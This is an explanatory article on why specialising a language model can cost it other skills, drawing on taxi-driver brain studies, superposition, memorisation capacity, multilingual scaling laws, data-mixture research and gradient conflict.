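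It isn't clear what causes the memory loss. In the men who qualified, brain scans showed growth in the back of the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation. Experienced drivers also have less grey matter at the front of the hippocampus. Woollett and Maguire speculate that memorising London's layout strengthens so many connections between nerve cells that the circuit has little room for new associations. In the 2009 study, the drivers' scores on the tests they did badly on didn't correlate with hippocampus volume or years on the job.

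The loss may also be reversible. Earlier work found the opposite pattern of brain volume and memory in retired drivers. Woollett and Maguire take this as a hint that the brain recovers once drivers no longer have to keep their knowledge of London ready for use.

Other kinds of expertise don't have the same effect on the brain. According to Discover's *How acquiring The Knowledge changes the brains of London cab drivers*, researchers haven't found an enlarged hippocampus in doctors or memory champions, who also learn a great deal. Woollett and Maguire cite research in which orchestral musicians were unusually good at mentally rotating three-dimensional shapes, perhaps because they sight-read so much. However, some musicians lose control of the hand movements they have practised most.

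### Why good test-takers are good at most tests

People who are good at one mental task tend to be better at others too, whereas we might expect them to be worse if losses like the taxi drivers' were common and large. When psychologists give many people a varied set of tests, such as vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles with shapes, the scores correlate positively. The general factor is a statistical summary of what the scores share. Richard Haier, a psychologist who studies intelligence, called it "the most replicated finding in all of psychology" on the Lex Fridman Podcast and said that it appears in all cultures.

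Such a correlation can hide a trade-off within each person, as with the developers who had 100 and 200 units of effort. Suppose two people each have 10 units of ability to divide between words and shapes. One divides them 6–4 and the other 4–6. Two more people have 20 units each and divide them 12–8 and 8–12. All four can improve at one skill only by getting worse at the other, unit for unit. Yet the correlation between the two skills across the group is 0.43, because the people with 20 units are better at both.

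The positive correlation does limit how lopsided people can be. If the same four people divided their units 9–1, 1–9, 18–2 and 2–18, the correlation would be −0.73. Since real correlations are positive, differences in overall ability must outweigh whatever trade-offs people face. The taxi studies fit this. The drivers had average IQs, and years of intense specialisation lowered their scores on a few memory tests without making them worse at thinking in general.

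### Overtime for a machine

Training compute is the counterpart of working hours. A month of chip time used to train on code can't also be used to train on prose. But unlike a person, who can't add hours to the week, a developer can rent more chips and train on both in the same month, because a training program can split each batch of text among thousands of chips. Compute still costs money, and the developer's staff have ordinary working weeks, which may be part of what Altman meant by "limited bandwidth".

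The comparison with a person's limited hours mostly stops applying once training is over. A woman who is at the office can't also be at her daughter's concert, but a developer with enough chips can run one copy of a model on a codebase while another copy writes a wedding speech. Ordinary use also doesn't change the model's parameters, so a year of writing code doesn't make it worse at writing speeches.

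Copying a model doesn't solve the taxi drivers' problem of losing one ability while gaining another, though. All the copies have the same parameters, so if training on code has damaged the model's prose, every copy writes worse prose. The developer could train two copies separately, one on code and one on prose, but would have two specialized models instead of one system that does both.

Still, a developer, unlike a taxi driver, can save a copy of the model before training and go back to it if the training goes wrong. It can also start again with a larger model, whereas a driver has to learn London with the hippocampus he already has, which can grow only a little. The drivers are therefore a reasonable analogy for one model of fixed size that learns a great deal in one domain, but a poor one for AI as a whole.

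### A child growing up or an adult choosing a career

Two commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about which stage of human life AI progress resembles. They were replying to *The bullseye framework*, a 2023 post expressing doubt that AI could conquer the world. The post argued that an AI would probably be flawed outside its main domain, like Bobby Fischer, whose conspiracy theories didn't harm his chess.

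One commenter, Erich, answered that developers would have ordinary reasons to train an AI in many of the relevant abilities. He listed eight, including strategic planning, cybersecurity, engineering and running large organisations. The other commenter thought an AI would have to be close to the best at all of them, and found this very unlikely because no human is.

Erich doubted that this followed, since he expected a general AI to improve at such tasks together. He pointed out that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, except tasks that neither could do or that GPT-3 already did perfectly. People, by contrast, typically improve in only one or a few domains in a given year, depending on where they put their effort.

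The other commenter replied that going from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was more like growing from 10 to 20 years old. Children get better at almost everything as they grow up, but adults still specialise, and the commenter expected frontier AI systems to specialise too. The commenter thought the chance of finding one person who outperforms 99.9% of workers in every area on Erich's list was "astronomically low", even though people with higher IQs do better at all sorts of tasks.

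The chance that a random person would be in the top 0.1% for all eight abilities depends heavily on how strongly the abilities correlate. If they were independent, the chance would be 0.001⁸, or one in a trillion trillion. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed bell curves, it would be about one in six million, and well over a thousand people alive today would qualify. These figures describe ability in the general population, but the commenter was talking about workers, who have trained for their jobs, and nobody has time to train for eight careers. So people specialise largely because they have limited time, and this is the part of the analogy that applies least well to AI.

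When Erich asked, the other commenter clarified that the claim was about one AI beating both all humans and all other AIs in every area. The commenter agreed that an unspecialised AI might surpass even the most specialised humans, given enough time. Felten made a similar point in reply to Kelly, that a general AI can lose to specialised AIs at every task and still beat every person.

Both comparisons can be right because they describe different events. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were separate models with different training budgets, so an improvement across the board doesn't show what either model would have lost by specialising. This case is like a growing child, except that a child eventually stops growing and a developer can keep building larger models for as long as it can pay for them. Training a pre-trained model further on particular skills is more like an adult choosing a career. If Every is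 right about which models shared a pre-training run, GPT-5.2's trouble with prose is like the adult's trade-off, while GPT-5.5 came from a new run and is more like another growing child.

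## Limited room in the model's parameters

Woollett and Maguire suspected that memorising London's streets left the taxi drivers' memory circuits little room for anything new. A language model of fixed size could also run out of room in its parameters. If that is why a model loses a skill, a larger model should be able to keep it.

Nearly all of a model's parameters take part in processing every text, whether it's a sonnet or a tax form. (Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are a partial exception.)

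### More features than dimensions

As a model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, and the parameters determine how one list turns into the next. Each list can be represented as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers often assume that each property of the text, or feature, has its own direction in this space. For example, "is written in French" might be one direction and "mentions a dog" another. A later layer can then measure how strongly a feature is present by how far the arrow extends in the feature's direction.

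Directions at right angles don't disturb each other, but a space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 such directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. In one experiment, a network had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

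Suppose the five directions, in order around the pentagon, stand for French, code, cooking, poetry and law. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart. A text whose only feature is French gives a reading of 1 for French, but also about 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) for code and law, and −0.81 for cooking and poetry. The network can remove these false readings by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negative results with zero. This filter fails on a French recipe, where French and cooking are both at 1.

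| Direction | French text: reading | French text: after filter | French recipe: reading | French recipe: after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Code | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Cooking | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Poetry | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Law | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

After filtering, the readings for the recipe miss both the French and the cooking, and they show some code that isn't there. A better filter wouldn't help, because the arrows for French and cooking add up to an arrow that points exactly in the direction for code.

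Real models have far more than two dimensions, which makes such errors much smaller. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of directions almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so each pair needs to overlap only slightly. Most features are also absent from most texts. If two unrelated features each appear in 1% of texts, they appear together in only 0.01%. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses this reasoning to explain why rare features can share space with few errors, and adds that toy models seem to avoid overlap between features that often occur together. Python code and rhyming couplets seldom appear in the same passage, so a model might be able to store both with little interference.

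However, a model also has to use what it stores. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes families of simple yes-or-no tasks for which a network needs more dimensions to compute all the answers than a layer needs to store them. The number of dimensions needed also depends on how later layers read the features. If a single linear formula has to recover every possible combination of features, having ten times as many present at once requires nearly a hundred times as many dimensions. More elaborate methods require only about ten times as many, apart from a logarithmic factor.

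Researchers have a harder time showing how much of this happens in large language models. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" what carries over from their toy networks. Researchers can choose the features in a toy network but have to estimate them in a language model. They commonly use a sparse autoencoder, which expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list. Shi and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. A long list of recovered features is therefore weak evidence that the model uses them.

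*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that in toy models whose features overlap heavily, each doubling of the number of dimensions nearly halved the loss. Language models also improve smoothly as they grow, possibly in part because their features become less crowded. But other mechanisms can also produce a smooth curve, so the similarity doesn't prove that crowding limits what a language model can do.

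### How much a parameter holds

Researchers can measure storage more directly by training a model to memorise random data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits of information (a bit is one yes-or-no answer), so each sequence carries 704 bits. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The improvement over chance shows how many bits the model has stored.

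As the researchers added sequences, the total amount the models memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 bits when each parameter was stored as a 16-bit number and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the size of every number added only about 9% to what the models could memorize. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the best way to store the data.

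At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can hold 3.6 billion bits. Suppose a developer wants it to learn two bodies of knowledge, one of 2.0 billion bits and the other of 2.5 billion. Either fits alone, but together they need 4.5 billion bits, so the model has to leave out at least 0.9 billion. A model with 1.25 billion parameters can hold 4.5 billion bits and learn both. The smaller model could also learn both if they shared 0.9 billion bits, since it would have to store those only once.

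The example is too uncertain to use for sizing models. Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, so applying the figure to a billion parameters is an extrapolation. Other experiments have produced lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites work by Allen-Zhu and Li that found about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar random-data test on another family of models and found about 0.8. At 2 bits, the two bodies of knowledge would need 2.25 billion parameters, and at 0.8 they would need about 5.6 billion.

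Ordinary text also differs from random tokens because it follows rules, such as those of grammar and arithmetic, that apply to many texts at once. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold 3.6 gigabytes, or about one two-thousandth of that text. It can't memorise most of the text, but it doesn't have to, because it can learn the rules instead. In their experiments with real text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With still more text, they memorised less of it and learned more of its general patterns.

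So a model whose parameters are full can still learn new skills. These may replace memorised passages that nobody needs, and a developer would notice a trade-off only if they replaced something useful.

A model with limited capacity learns whatever lowers its overall loss the most and leaves out the rest. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) compares this to packing a knapsack, and considers a model trained on a mixture of ordinary web text and a dataset dense with facts. If the model is too small, or the facts make up too small a share of the training text, it does best by using all its capacity for web text. Above a threshold, the facts become worth learning. Shrinking a model slightly might therefore make one kind of knowledge almost disappear, rather than make every skill a little worse.

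### Many languages in one model

Languages are a good test of these ideas because researchers can add them one at a time and measure how much performance drops in each. According to *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* (2026), Conneau and colleagues described in 2020 how adding languages to a model of fixed size at first helps those with little training text, because they benefit from what the model learns in the others. After enough additions, performance in each language starts to fall. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality.

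Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured how strong the curse is. They ran 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the ones that varied the number of languages:

L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

L is the loss in one language, K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens in that language. L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. The middle term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the last is the loss from having too little data. A, B, α and β are positive constants. The exponents φ, estimated at 0.11, and ψ, estimated at −0.04, determine how these two terms change with the number of languages. If a developer quadruples the number of languages without changing the model's size or the data per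 language, the middle term rises by about 16%. The last term falls by about 5%, because text in one language partly substitutes for text in another.

Longpre and colleagues call this a mild curse. To serve four times as many languages just as well with the least compute, a developer needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as many training tokens in total, which is 32% less data per language. By the same formula, sixteen times as many languages would need a model only about twice as large.

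The alternative is to train four separate models, each serving a quarter of the languages. Together they would need four times as many parameters as the original model, while the single larger model needs only 1.4 times as many, so the languages must have a great deal in common. But the single model saves hardly any training compute. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the single model needs about 1.4 × 2.74 = 3.84 times the original compute, compared with 4 times for the separate models.

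Some languages share a model better than others. Longpre and colleagues measured this by comparing a 2-billion-parameter model trained on one language with a model of the same size trained half on that language and half on another. Only half of the bilingual model's tokens were in the language being tested, so if it needed exactly twice as many tokens to reach the same loss, the second language had neither helped nor hurt. They tested 80 pairs this way and estimated the rest from other training runs.

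Related languages, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, or Swedish and Norwegian, helped each other. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, and French for 16. Urdu and Pashto interfered with every language in the comparison. A shared writing system made a large difference, but even pairs that shared one had a slightly negative score on average. Across all pairs, how much language A helped B was almost unrelated to how much B helped A.

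The harmful language pairs did less harm in larger models, but training for longer made little difference. This is what we would expect if the languages were competing for room in the parameters, although larger models might also be less affected by conflicting updates.

*Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) tested the effect of size while keeping the data and compute for each language fixed. Pixel language models read pictures of text instead of tokens. Adding languages to the original four lowered performance in those four on all five benchmarks. A larger model with the full set of languages did better than the small four-language model on all five, so the extra parameters more than made up for the loss. However, a large model trained on only the original four languages might have scored higher still. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the larger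 model avoided the loss from adding languages or was simply better at everything.

In this experiment, adding languages in a familiar script did about as much harm as adding languages in new scripts. This is a little surprising given Longpre and colleagues' finding about writing systems, and suggests that the finding may not apply to models that take pictures as input.

Other researchers have added hundreds of languages without finding a curse. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), a model with 3 billion parameters did no worse in English when the number of languages rose from 25 to 400, as long as the amount of English text stayed the same. The paper attributes the curse to limited capacity and poor or badly distributed data, rather than to the number of languages. This result may differ from Longpre and colleagues' formula because they gave every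 language an equal share of the training text. If most of the 375 added languages had little text, they may have taken up little of the model's capacity, as the knapsack argument would predict. Model size may also matter, since *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) notes that the curse affects small models most and that large ones may show little of it.

*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason to doubt that the number of languages sets a hard limit. It proves that the space in which a model represents words and sentences needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 100 languages to 1,000 would take no more extra space than going from 10 to 100. The proof concerns how the representations are arranged, and a model still needs parameters to store each new language's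 vocabulary. The paper did find that trained models performed worse as languages were added, but how much worse depended on the data, the compute and the evaluation method. At least some of the loss may therefore come from how developers train models today.

"Capacity" can also be a loose label. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studied models that turn informal spelling into standard spelling. Performance peaked at two or three languages on average and had fallen about 40% with twelve. Total training data grew with each language, so a shrinking pool of data can't explain the drop. But the paper uses "capacity" for several possible causes, including interference between languages, and says its experiments can't separate them.

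### Did LegalOne run out of room?

In *LegalOne*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a small model got worse at general tasks after learning law because its parameters had too little room. They built three models for Chinese legal work, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen3 base models. Before fine-tuning, they trained the models on about 100 billion more tokens, 60% legal and 40% general, a step they call mid-training. They also fine-tuned copies that had skipped this step, and tested all the models on school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics (Math500) and Chinese exam questions in many subjects (C-Eval).

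| Test | Parameters | Fine-tuning only | Mid-training and fine-tuning | The same plus reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.7 billion | 62.62 | 48.98 | 49.58 |
| GSM8K | 4 billion | 74.67 | 77.71 | 81.43 |
| GSM8K | 8 billion | 84.0 | 83.7 | 85.9 |
| Math500 | 1.7 billion | 24.6 | 26.8 | 33.6 |
| Math500 | 4 billion | 33.4 | 61.0 | 63.8 |
| Math500 | 8 billion | 60.6 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
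| C-Eval | 1.7 billion | 45.00 | 38.80 | 46.72 |
| C-Eval | 4 billion | 41.65 | 59.43 | 62.07 |
| C-Eval | 8 billion | 69.28 | 65.04 | 70.65 |

Li and colleagues report a "slight degradation" in smaller models such as the 1.7-billion-parameter one, but that model's 13.6-point drop on GSM8K is more than slight. They attribute the degradation to a "capacity bottleneck", meaning that the model had too few parameters for both the new legal knowledge and its existing general knowledge. They didn't test this explanation, and the table only partly supports it.

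The 4-billion-parameter model had no such drop on GSM8K, and the 8-billion-parameter model dropped by only 0.3 points, which is consistent with the smallest model running short of room. But the smallest model improved slightly on the harder mathematics. On C-Eval, mid-training lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score by about 4 points and raised the 4-billion-parameter model's by about 18. If limited room were the only cause, the largest model should have been the least likely to lose performance.

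The last column is even harder to explain by a shortage of room. Reinforcement learning, which used only legal tasks, raised the smallest model's C-Eval score to 46.72, above the 45.00 it had without mid-training. The training added no parameters, and more legal training is unlikely to have freed space for general knowledge. The model probably still had much of the knowledge that C-Eval tests, but had become worse at using it.

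Performance on GSM8K didn't recover, so that loss is the best candidate for a real capacity limit. But the model may have forgotten some arithmetic because the later legal training changed parameters that arithmetic depended on. The smallest model also learned the most law from mid-training, scoring 13.5 points higher on JEC-QA, a legal exam, than it did without mid-training, compared with a 3.8-point difference for the 8-billion-parameter model. The training may have changed the smallest model more, and so harmed its arithmetic more, even if that model had room to spare.

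Li and colleagues could test this by training several copies of the 1.7-billion-parameter model on the same legal text plus different amounts of arithmetic. If one copy got back to about 62 on GSM8K and still did as well on the legal exam, the model has enough room for both skills. If no copy could do both, however long it trained, but a slightly larger model could, the capacity explanation would be much more convincing.

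## Dividing a fixed amount of training data

Even a model with spare capacity learns only from the text in its training run, and that run has a fixed length. The data mixture is the share of the text that comes from each domain. In a run of a trillion tokens, using more of them for code leaves fewer for the other domains.

Suppose a developer trains a model on code and prose, and training on one neither helps nor harms performance on the other. In each domain, the part of the loss that depends on data is proportional to D^−0.3, where D is the number of tokens from that domain. Going from a 50/50 mixture to 80/20 gives code 1.6 times as many tokens. Since 1.6^−0.3 is about 0.87, this part of the loss on code falls by 13%. Prose has only 0.4 times as many tokens, and 0.4^−0.3 is about 1.32, so the same part of its loss rises by 32%.

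| Total data | Code / prose | Change in code loss | Change in prose loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 / 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 80 / 20 | −13% | +32% |
| 1 | 90 / 10 | −16% | +62% |
| 2.5 | 80 / 20 | −34% | 0 |

The trade-off worsens as the share of code grows. Moving from 80/20 to 90/10 lowers the code loss by another 3 points but raises the prose loss by 30. With two and a half times as much data in total, a 20% share contains as many tokens as a 50% share did before, so prose recovers fully and code improves too. If GPT-5.2's prose suffered because its training text contained too much code, which OpenAI hasn't said, a longer run with the same mixture could have fixed it.

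An exponent of 0.3 is realistic, at least for code. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on code and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = 0.2193 + 534.374 / N^0.4853 + 76.0743 / D^0.2983

For a model with 2 billion parameters (N), cutting the code from 50 billion tokens to 20 billion raises the last term by 31%. The total loss rises by only 5%, from 0.285 to 0.300, because the first two terms don't depend on the amount of data. The 32% in the example is also a rise in one part of the loss, and users might barely notice it if that part is small.

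### When text from one domain helps another

The example assumed that code teaches a model nothing about prose. Longpre and colleagues dropped this assumption in a second formula for their multilingual models, which replaces D with an effective amount of data. Leaving out its correction for repeated text, the two-domain version is

D_eff = D_own + τ · D_other

where τ is how much a token from the other domain is worth compared with one from the domain itself. The next table applies this to the move from 50/50 to 80/20, with the same τ in both directions.

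| τ | Change in code loss | Change in prose loss | Total data needed to restore prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −15% | +49% | 3.75 times |
| 0 | −13% | +32% | 2.5 times |
| 0.25 | −9% | +14% | 1.56 times |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 times |

If four tokens of code improve the model's prose as much as one token of prose does, the damage to prose is less than half as large. The trade-off remains because a token of prose still improves prose more than a token of code does. It disappears only at τ = 1, when both kinds of token help equally and the mixture no longer matters.

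The weights clearly matter for languages. A version of the formula that ignored text in other languages explained about 70% of the variation in loss, and accounting for that text raised this to 98%. Giving the main partner languages separate weights also improved the formula's predictions for mixtures that weren't used to fit it, raising the share of variation explained from 66% to 82%.

Training on one programming language can also improve performance in another. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), a different paper with the same main title as Luo and colleagues', compared two ways of training on 128 billion tokens. One model trained twice on the same 64 billion tokens of a single programming language, while another trained on them once and then on 64 billion tokens of a second language. For most languages with little training text, adding the second language improved performance in the first.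 However, the second language only had to help more than repeating the same code, which is easier than helping more than new code in the first language.

The value of τ may also change with the size of the run. Luo and colleagues repeated their 117 runs with a mixture of 70% code and 30% ordinary text, and again with the proportions reversed. Ordinary text helped with code when there was little code to learn from, but hurt at larger budgets. They counted only code tokens when comparing models, so the ordinary text didn't replace any code. Less training on code therefore can't explain the harm at larger budgets, which looks like negative transfer.

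### Choosing text to match a test

Developers can also pick individual documents. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) did this using ten common benchmarks. The researchers used an existing model to turn each benchmark question and each of 10 million web documents into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each question, they ranked the documents by how similar their numbers were to the question's, then scored each document by its best rank for any question. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise high-scoring documents, ran it on the whole collection of 24 trillion tokens, and kept the top 10%.

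To avoid training on the answers, they matched documents to the benchmarks' training questions and removed passages that overlapped with the test questions. Lambada has no training questions, so they set aside a third of its test questions for matching. They then trained models with about 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens each, targeting one benchmark at a time and then all ten together.

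Four of the benchmarks show the pattern. In Winogrande, the model picks which of two things a sentence refers to, and in Lambada, it predicts the last word of a passage. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions, and TriviaQA has trivia questions.

| Benchmark targeted | Winogrande | Lambada | MMLU | TriviaQA | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 71.2 | 27.4 | 33.7 | 56.0 |
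| Winogrande | 72.2 | 75.7 | 27.7 | 21.7 | 54.6 |
| Lambada | 70.6 | 75.5 | 26.2 | 25.5 | 52.1 |
| MMLU | 69.7 | 59.2 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 65.7 | 67.0 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| All ten | 71.0 | 74.0 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

Targeting Winogrande raised the Lambada score by 4.5 points, about as much as targeting Lambada itself. It left the MMLU score at 27.7, close to the 27.4 of the model trained on unselected text, which was barely better than guessing among four answers. The paper says targeting Winogrande hurt MMLU, but the score was low only compared with that of the model whose text targeted MMLU, which scored 25 points higher. The TriviaQA score, however, fell from 33.7 without selection to 21.7. Chance is very unlikely to explain that drop, because when the researchers trained ten models using the same selection method with different random starts, TriviaQA scores had a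 standard deviation of only 0.84.

The model trained on text selected for all ten benchmarks beat the model trained on unselected text on every one. The paper's claim that joint targeting avoids the trade-offs is mostly right, but the joint model was on average 2.7 points behind the ten specialists on their own benchmarks. The gap ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 8.4 on TriviaQA. The model trained on unselected text was well short of the Pareto frontier, so all ten scores could improve at once, but some competition between the benchmarks remained.

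Selecting text to target these ten benchmarks also lowered scores on some other tests. The researchers trained models for ten times as long, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and tested them on 39 further benchmarks. The model trained on text selected for the original ten averaged 44.2 on the other 39, the same as the model trained on unselected text, but its score on symbolic problems, such as arithmetic and logic, was lower (20.8 compared with 22.5). A model trained on text selected for the 39 averaged 46.4 on them. On the original ten, it scored 65.0, compared with 66.5 for the model trained on text selected for those ten and 63.3 for the model trained on unselected text.

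The researchers also selected web pages that resembled a particular source. Without this selection, the average on the ten benchmarks was 56.0. Pages resembling GitHub, a site where programmers share code, lowered it to 52.3, and pages resembling scientific papers on arXiv lowered it to 52.6. Pages resembling Wikipedia made almost no difference, at 55.9. Pages resembling a collection of generated mathematics questions raised the average to 60.4, although none of the ten benchmarks is a mathematics test. Perhaps training on pages that look like questions and answers helps a model answer benchmark questions. None of the ten benchmarks tests coding either, so the average would not show whether the pages resembling GitHub improved coding.

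Less selective filtering worked better with larger computing budgets. With 10²⁰ arithmetic operations for training, keeping the top 3% of the text worked best, whereas with 10²³ the researchers predicted that keeping the top 30% would. This suggests that the performance lost by specialising the data may shrink as models and training runs grow. The trend was weaker in a second collection of web text, and when training runs grew longer but model size stayed fixed. The study didn't cover code or check whether the differences remain after post-training.

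### More parameters or more data

A developer with a fixed amount of compute also has to choose between a larger model and a longer run. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so 6 × 10¹⁸ operations can train 250 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, or 500 million parameters on 2 billion tokens. If one skill benefits more from the first option and another from the second, a single general model can't be ideal for both.

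Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) compared knowledge and reasoning in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, using code as a stand-in for reasoning. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets. The usual recommendation for splitting compute between parameters and data is based on the overall loss on a sample of text. Factual questions did best with more parameters than this recommends, and code did best with more data.

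Roberts and colleagues used training text that was about 58% fact-rich documents and 20% code, so code's smaller share might have explained why it seemed to need more data. To test this, they varied the share of facts from 22% to 85% and the share of code from 11% to 84% at the smallest budget. Raising either share increased the best model size for that skill, so the mixture explained part of the difference. But at equal shares, the best model size was still larger for factual questions than for code. They suspect that facts are harder to compress than code and so take up more of a model's limited capacity.

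When code was about 2.1 times as common as factual text, both skills had the same best model size, but they still competed for data. As the ratio of code to factual text rose, the loss rose steadily on two samples of web pages and fell steadily on a sample of code.

Luo and colleagues also found that code needs a lot of data. They trained three models with roughly the same large amount of compute. The best model had 150 tokens per parameter and a loss of 0.254. The loss was 0.257 with 20 tokens per parameter, a common recommendation for ordinary text, and 0.259 with 424. Using less than a seventh of the best model's ratio therefore raised the loss by only about 1%, much less than the 5% rise from cutting the code to 20 billion tokens in the earlier calculation.

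The balance between parameters and data may be a minor source of trade-offs in large models. Roberts and colleagues found that the best model size differed between samples of text by more than 30% at the smallest budget, but by just over 10% at the three largest. However, they varied the mix of training data only at the smallest budget, because varying it at all nine budgets would have required training well over a thousand larger models. Code may also be a poor stand-in for other kinds of reasoning.

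### Predicting the best mixture

Trying many mixtures on a large model is too expensive, so researchers usually test them on small models and extrapolate. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, used this formula for the loss on a chosen kind of text:

L = E + 1 / (C₁h₁^γ₁ + … + C_k h_k^γ_k) + A / N^α + B / D^β

Each h is one domain's share of the training text, and D is now the total number of tokens. The researchers estimate the other letters, which are constants, from small runs. They fitted the formula to models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used it to predict the losses of models with 3 billion and 7 billion. The average error was 0.3% on one collection of web text and 4.5% on Wikipedia.

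They then trained 7-billion-parameter models on four mixtures: the training collection's original proportions, equal shares, a mixture chosen to minimise the predicted average loss across the seven training domains, and one chosen to minimise the predicted loss on OpenHermes, a small set of high-quality examples. The last two each had the lowest loss on their own target. The OpenHermes mixture scored 37 on MMLU, compared with 32 for the average-loss mixture, 30 for equal shares and 25 for the original proportions. But the original proportions did best on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, with 43 against 40 for the other three. A formula can find the best mixture for a given goal, but the developer still has to decide how much each skill matters.

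The mixture term in this formula contains neither N nor D, so, taken literally, the handicap of a small share never shrinks, however large the model or the run. That contradicts the example with code and prose. A permanent handicap also seems unlikely, because even a 1% share of a long enough run would contain more prose than the model could learn from. Shukor and colleagues also fitted a version in which the terms for model size and data depend on the mixture, but it keeps the same mixture term, which never shrinks.

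Newer formulas, such as those described in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026), add terms for the extra help or interference that arises when several domains appear together. Smooth formulas can still miss abrupt changes, such as the threshold for learning facts reported in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*.

Small experiments can also mislead when good text is scarce. *Repetition Mismatch: Why Data Mixture Experiments Don't Scale and How to Fix Them* (2026) addresses this problem, and Shukor and colleagues concede that their formula assumes an unlimited supply of every kind of text. Suppose a developer has 10 billion tokens of legal text and gives law a 20% share of the training data. A test run of 20 billion tokens uses 4 billion legal tokens, once each. A full run of a trillion tokens needs 200 billion, so all the legal text has to be used 20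 times. In Longpre and colleagues' formula, each further pass is worth less than the one before, and the total value of the text approaches a ceiling. Near that ceiling, a longer run adds almost nothing to the model's knowledge of law, and the developer has to find new legal text or related text that helps.

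## Conflicting updates when skills are trained together

Conflicting updates could explain why training on ordinary text made some of Luo and colleagues' models worse at code. A parameter change that lowers the loss on ordinary text may raise the loss on code.

### What a step for one skill does to another

Call the two skills A and B, and their gradients g_A and g_B. If a training step changes the parameters by a small amount δ, B's loss changes by about g_B · δ. The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results. A step for A sets δ = −ηg_A, where η is the step size, so the change in B's loss is

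ΔL_B ≈ −η g_A · g_B

*Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Hoang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to explain how fine-tuning a model in one language can harm its performance in another.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the loss gradients for skills A and B are g_A = (3, 1) and g_B = (−1, 2), and the step size is 0.1. The dot product of A's gradient with itself is 3×3 + 1×1 = 10, so a gradient descent step on A's loss lowers that loss by about 1.0. The dot product of the two gradients is 3×(−1) + 1×2 = −1, so the same step raises B's loss by about 0.1. The step lowers both parameters. Lowering the second helps both skills, but it reduces B's loss by only about 0.2, while lowering the first raises B's loss by about 0.3.

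A negative dot product therefore means interference, and a positive one means positive transfer. The formula is symmetric, so a step of the same size for B would also raise A's loss by 0.1. But the transfer that Longpre and colleagues measured between languages was far from symmetric. The formula describes one small step and leaves out the curvature of the loss, so it can't predict the result of a whole training run.

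### Gradient surgery

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed removing the conflicting part of each gradient before taking the step. Their method, PCGrad, leaves the gradients alone if their dot product is zero or positive. If it is negative, the method replaces A's gradient with

g_A − (g_A · g_B / |g_B|²) g_B

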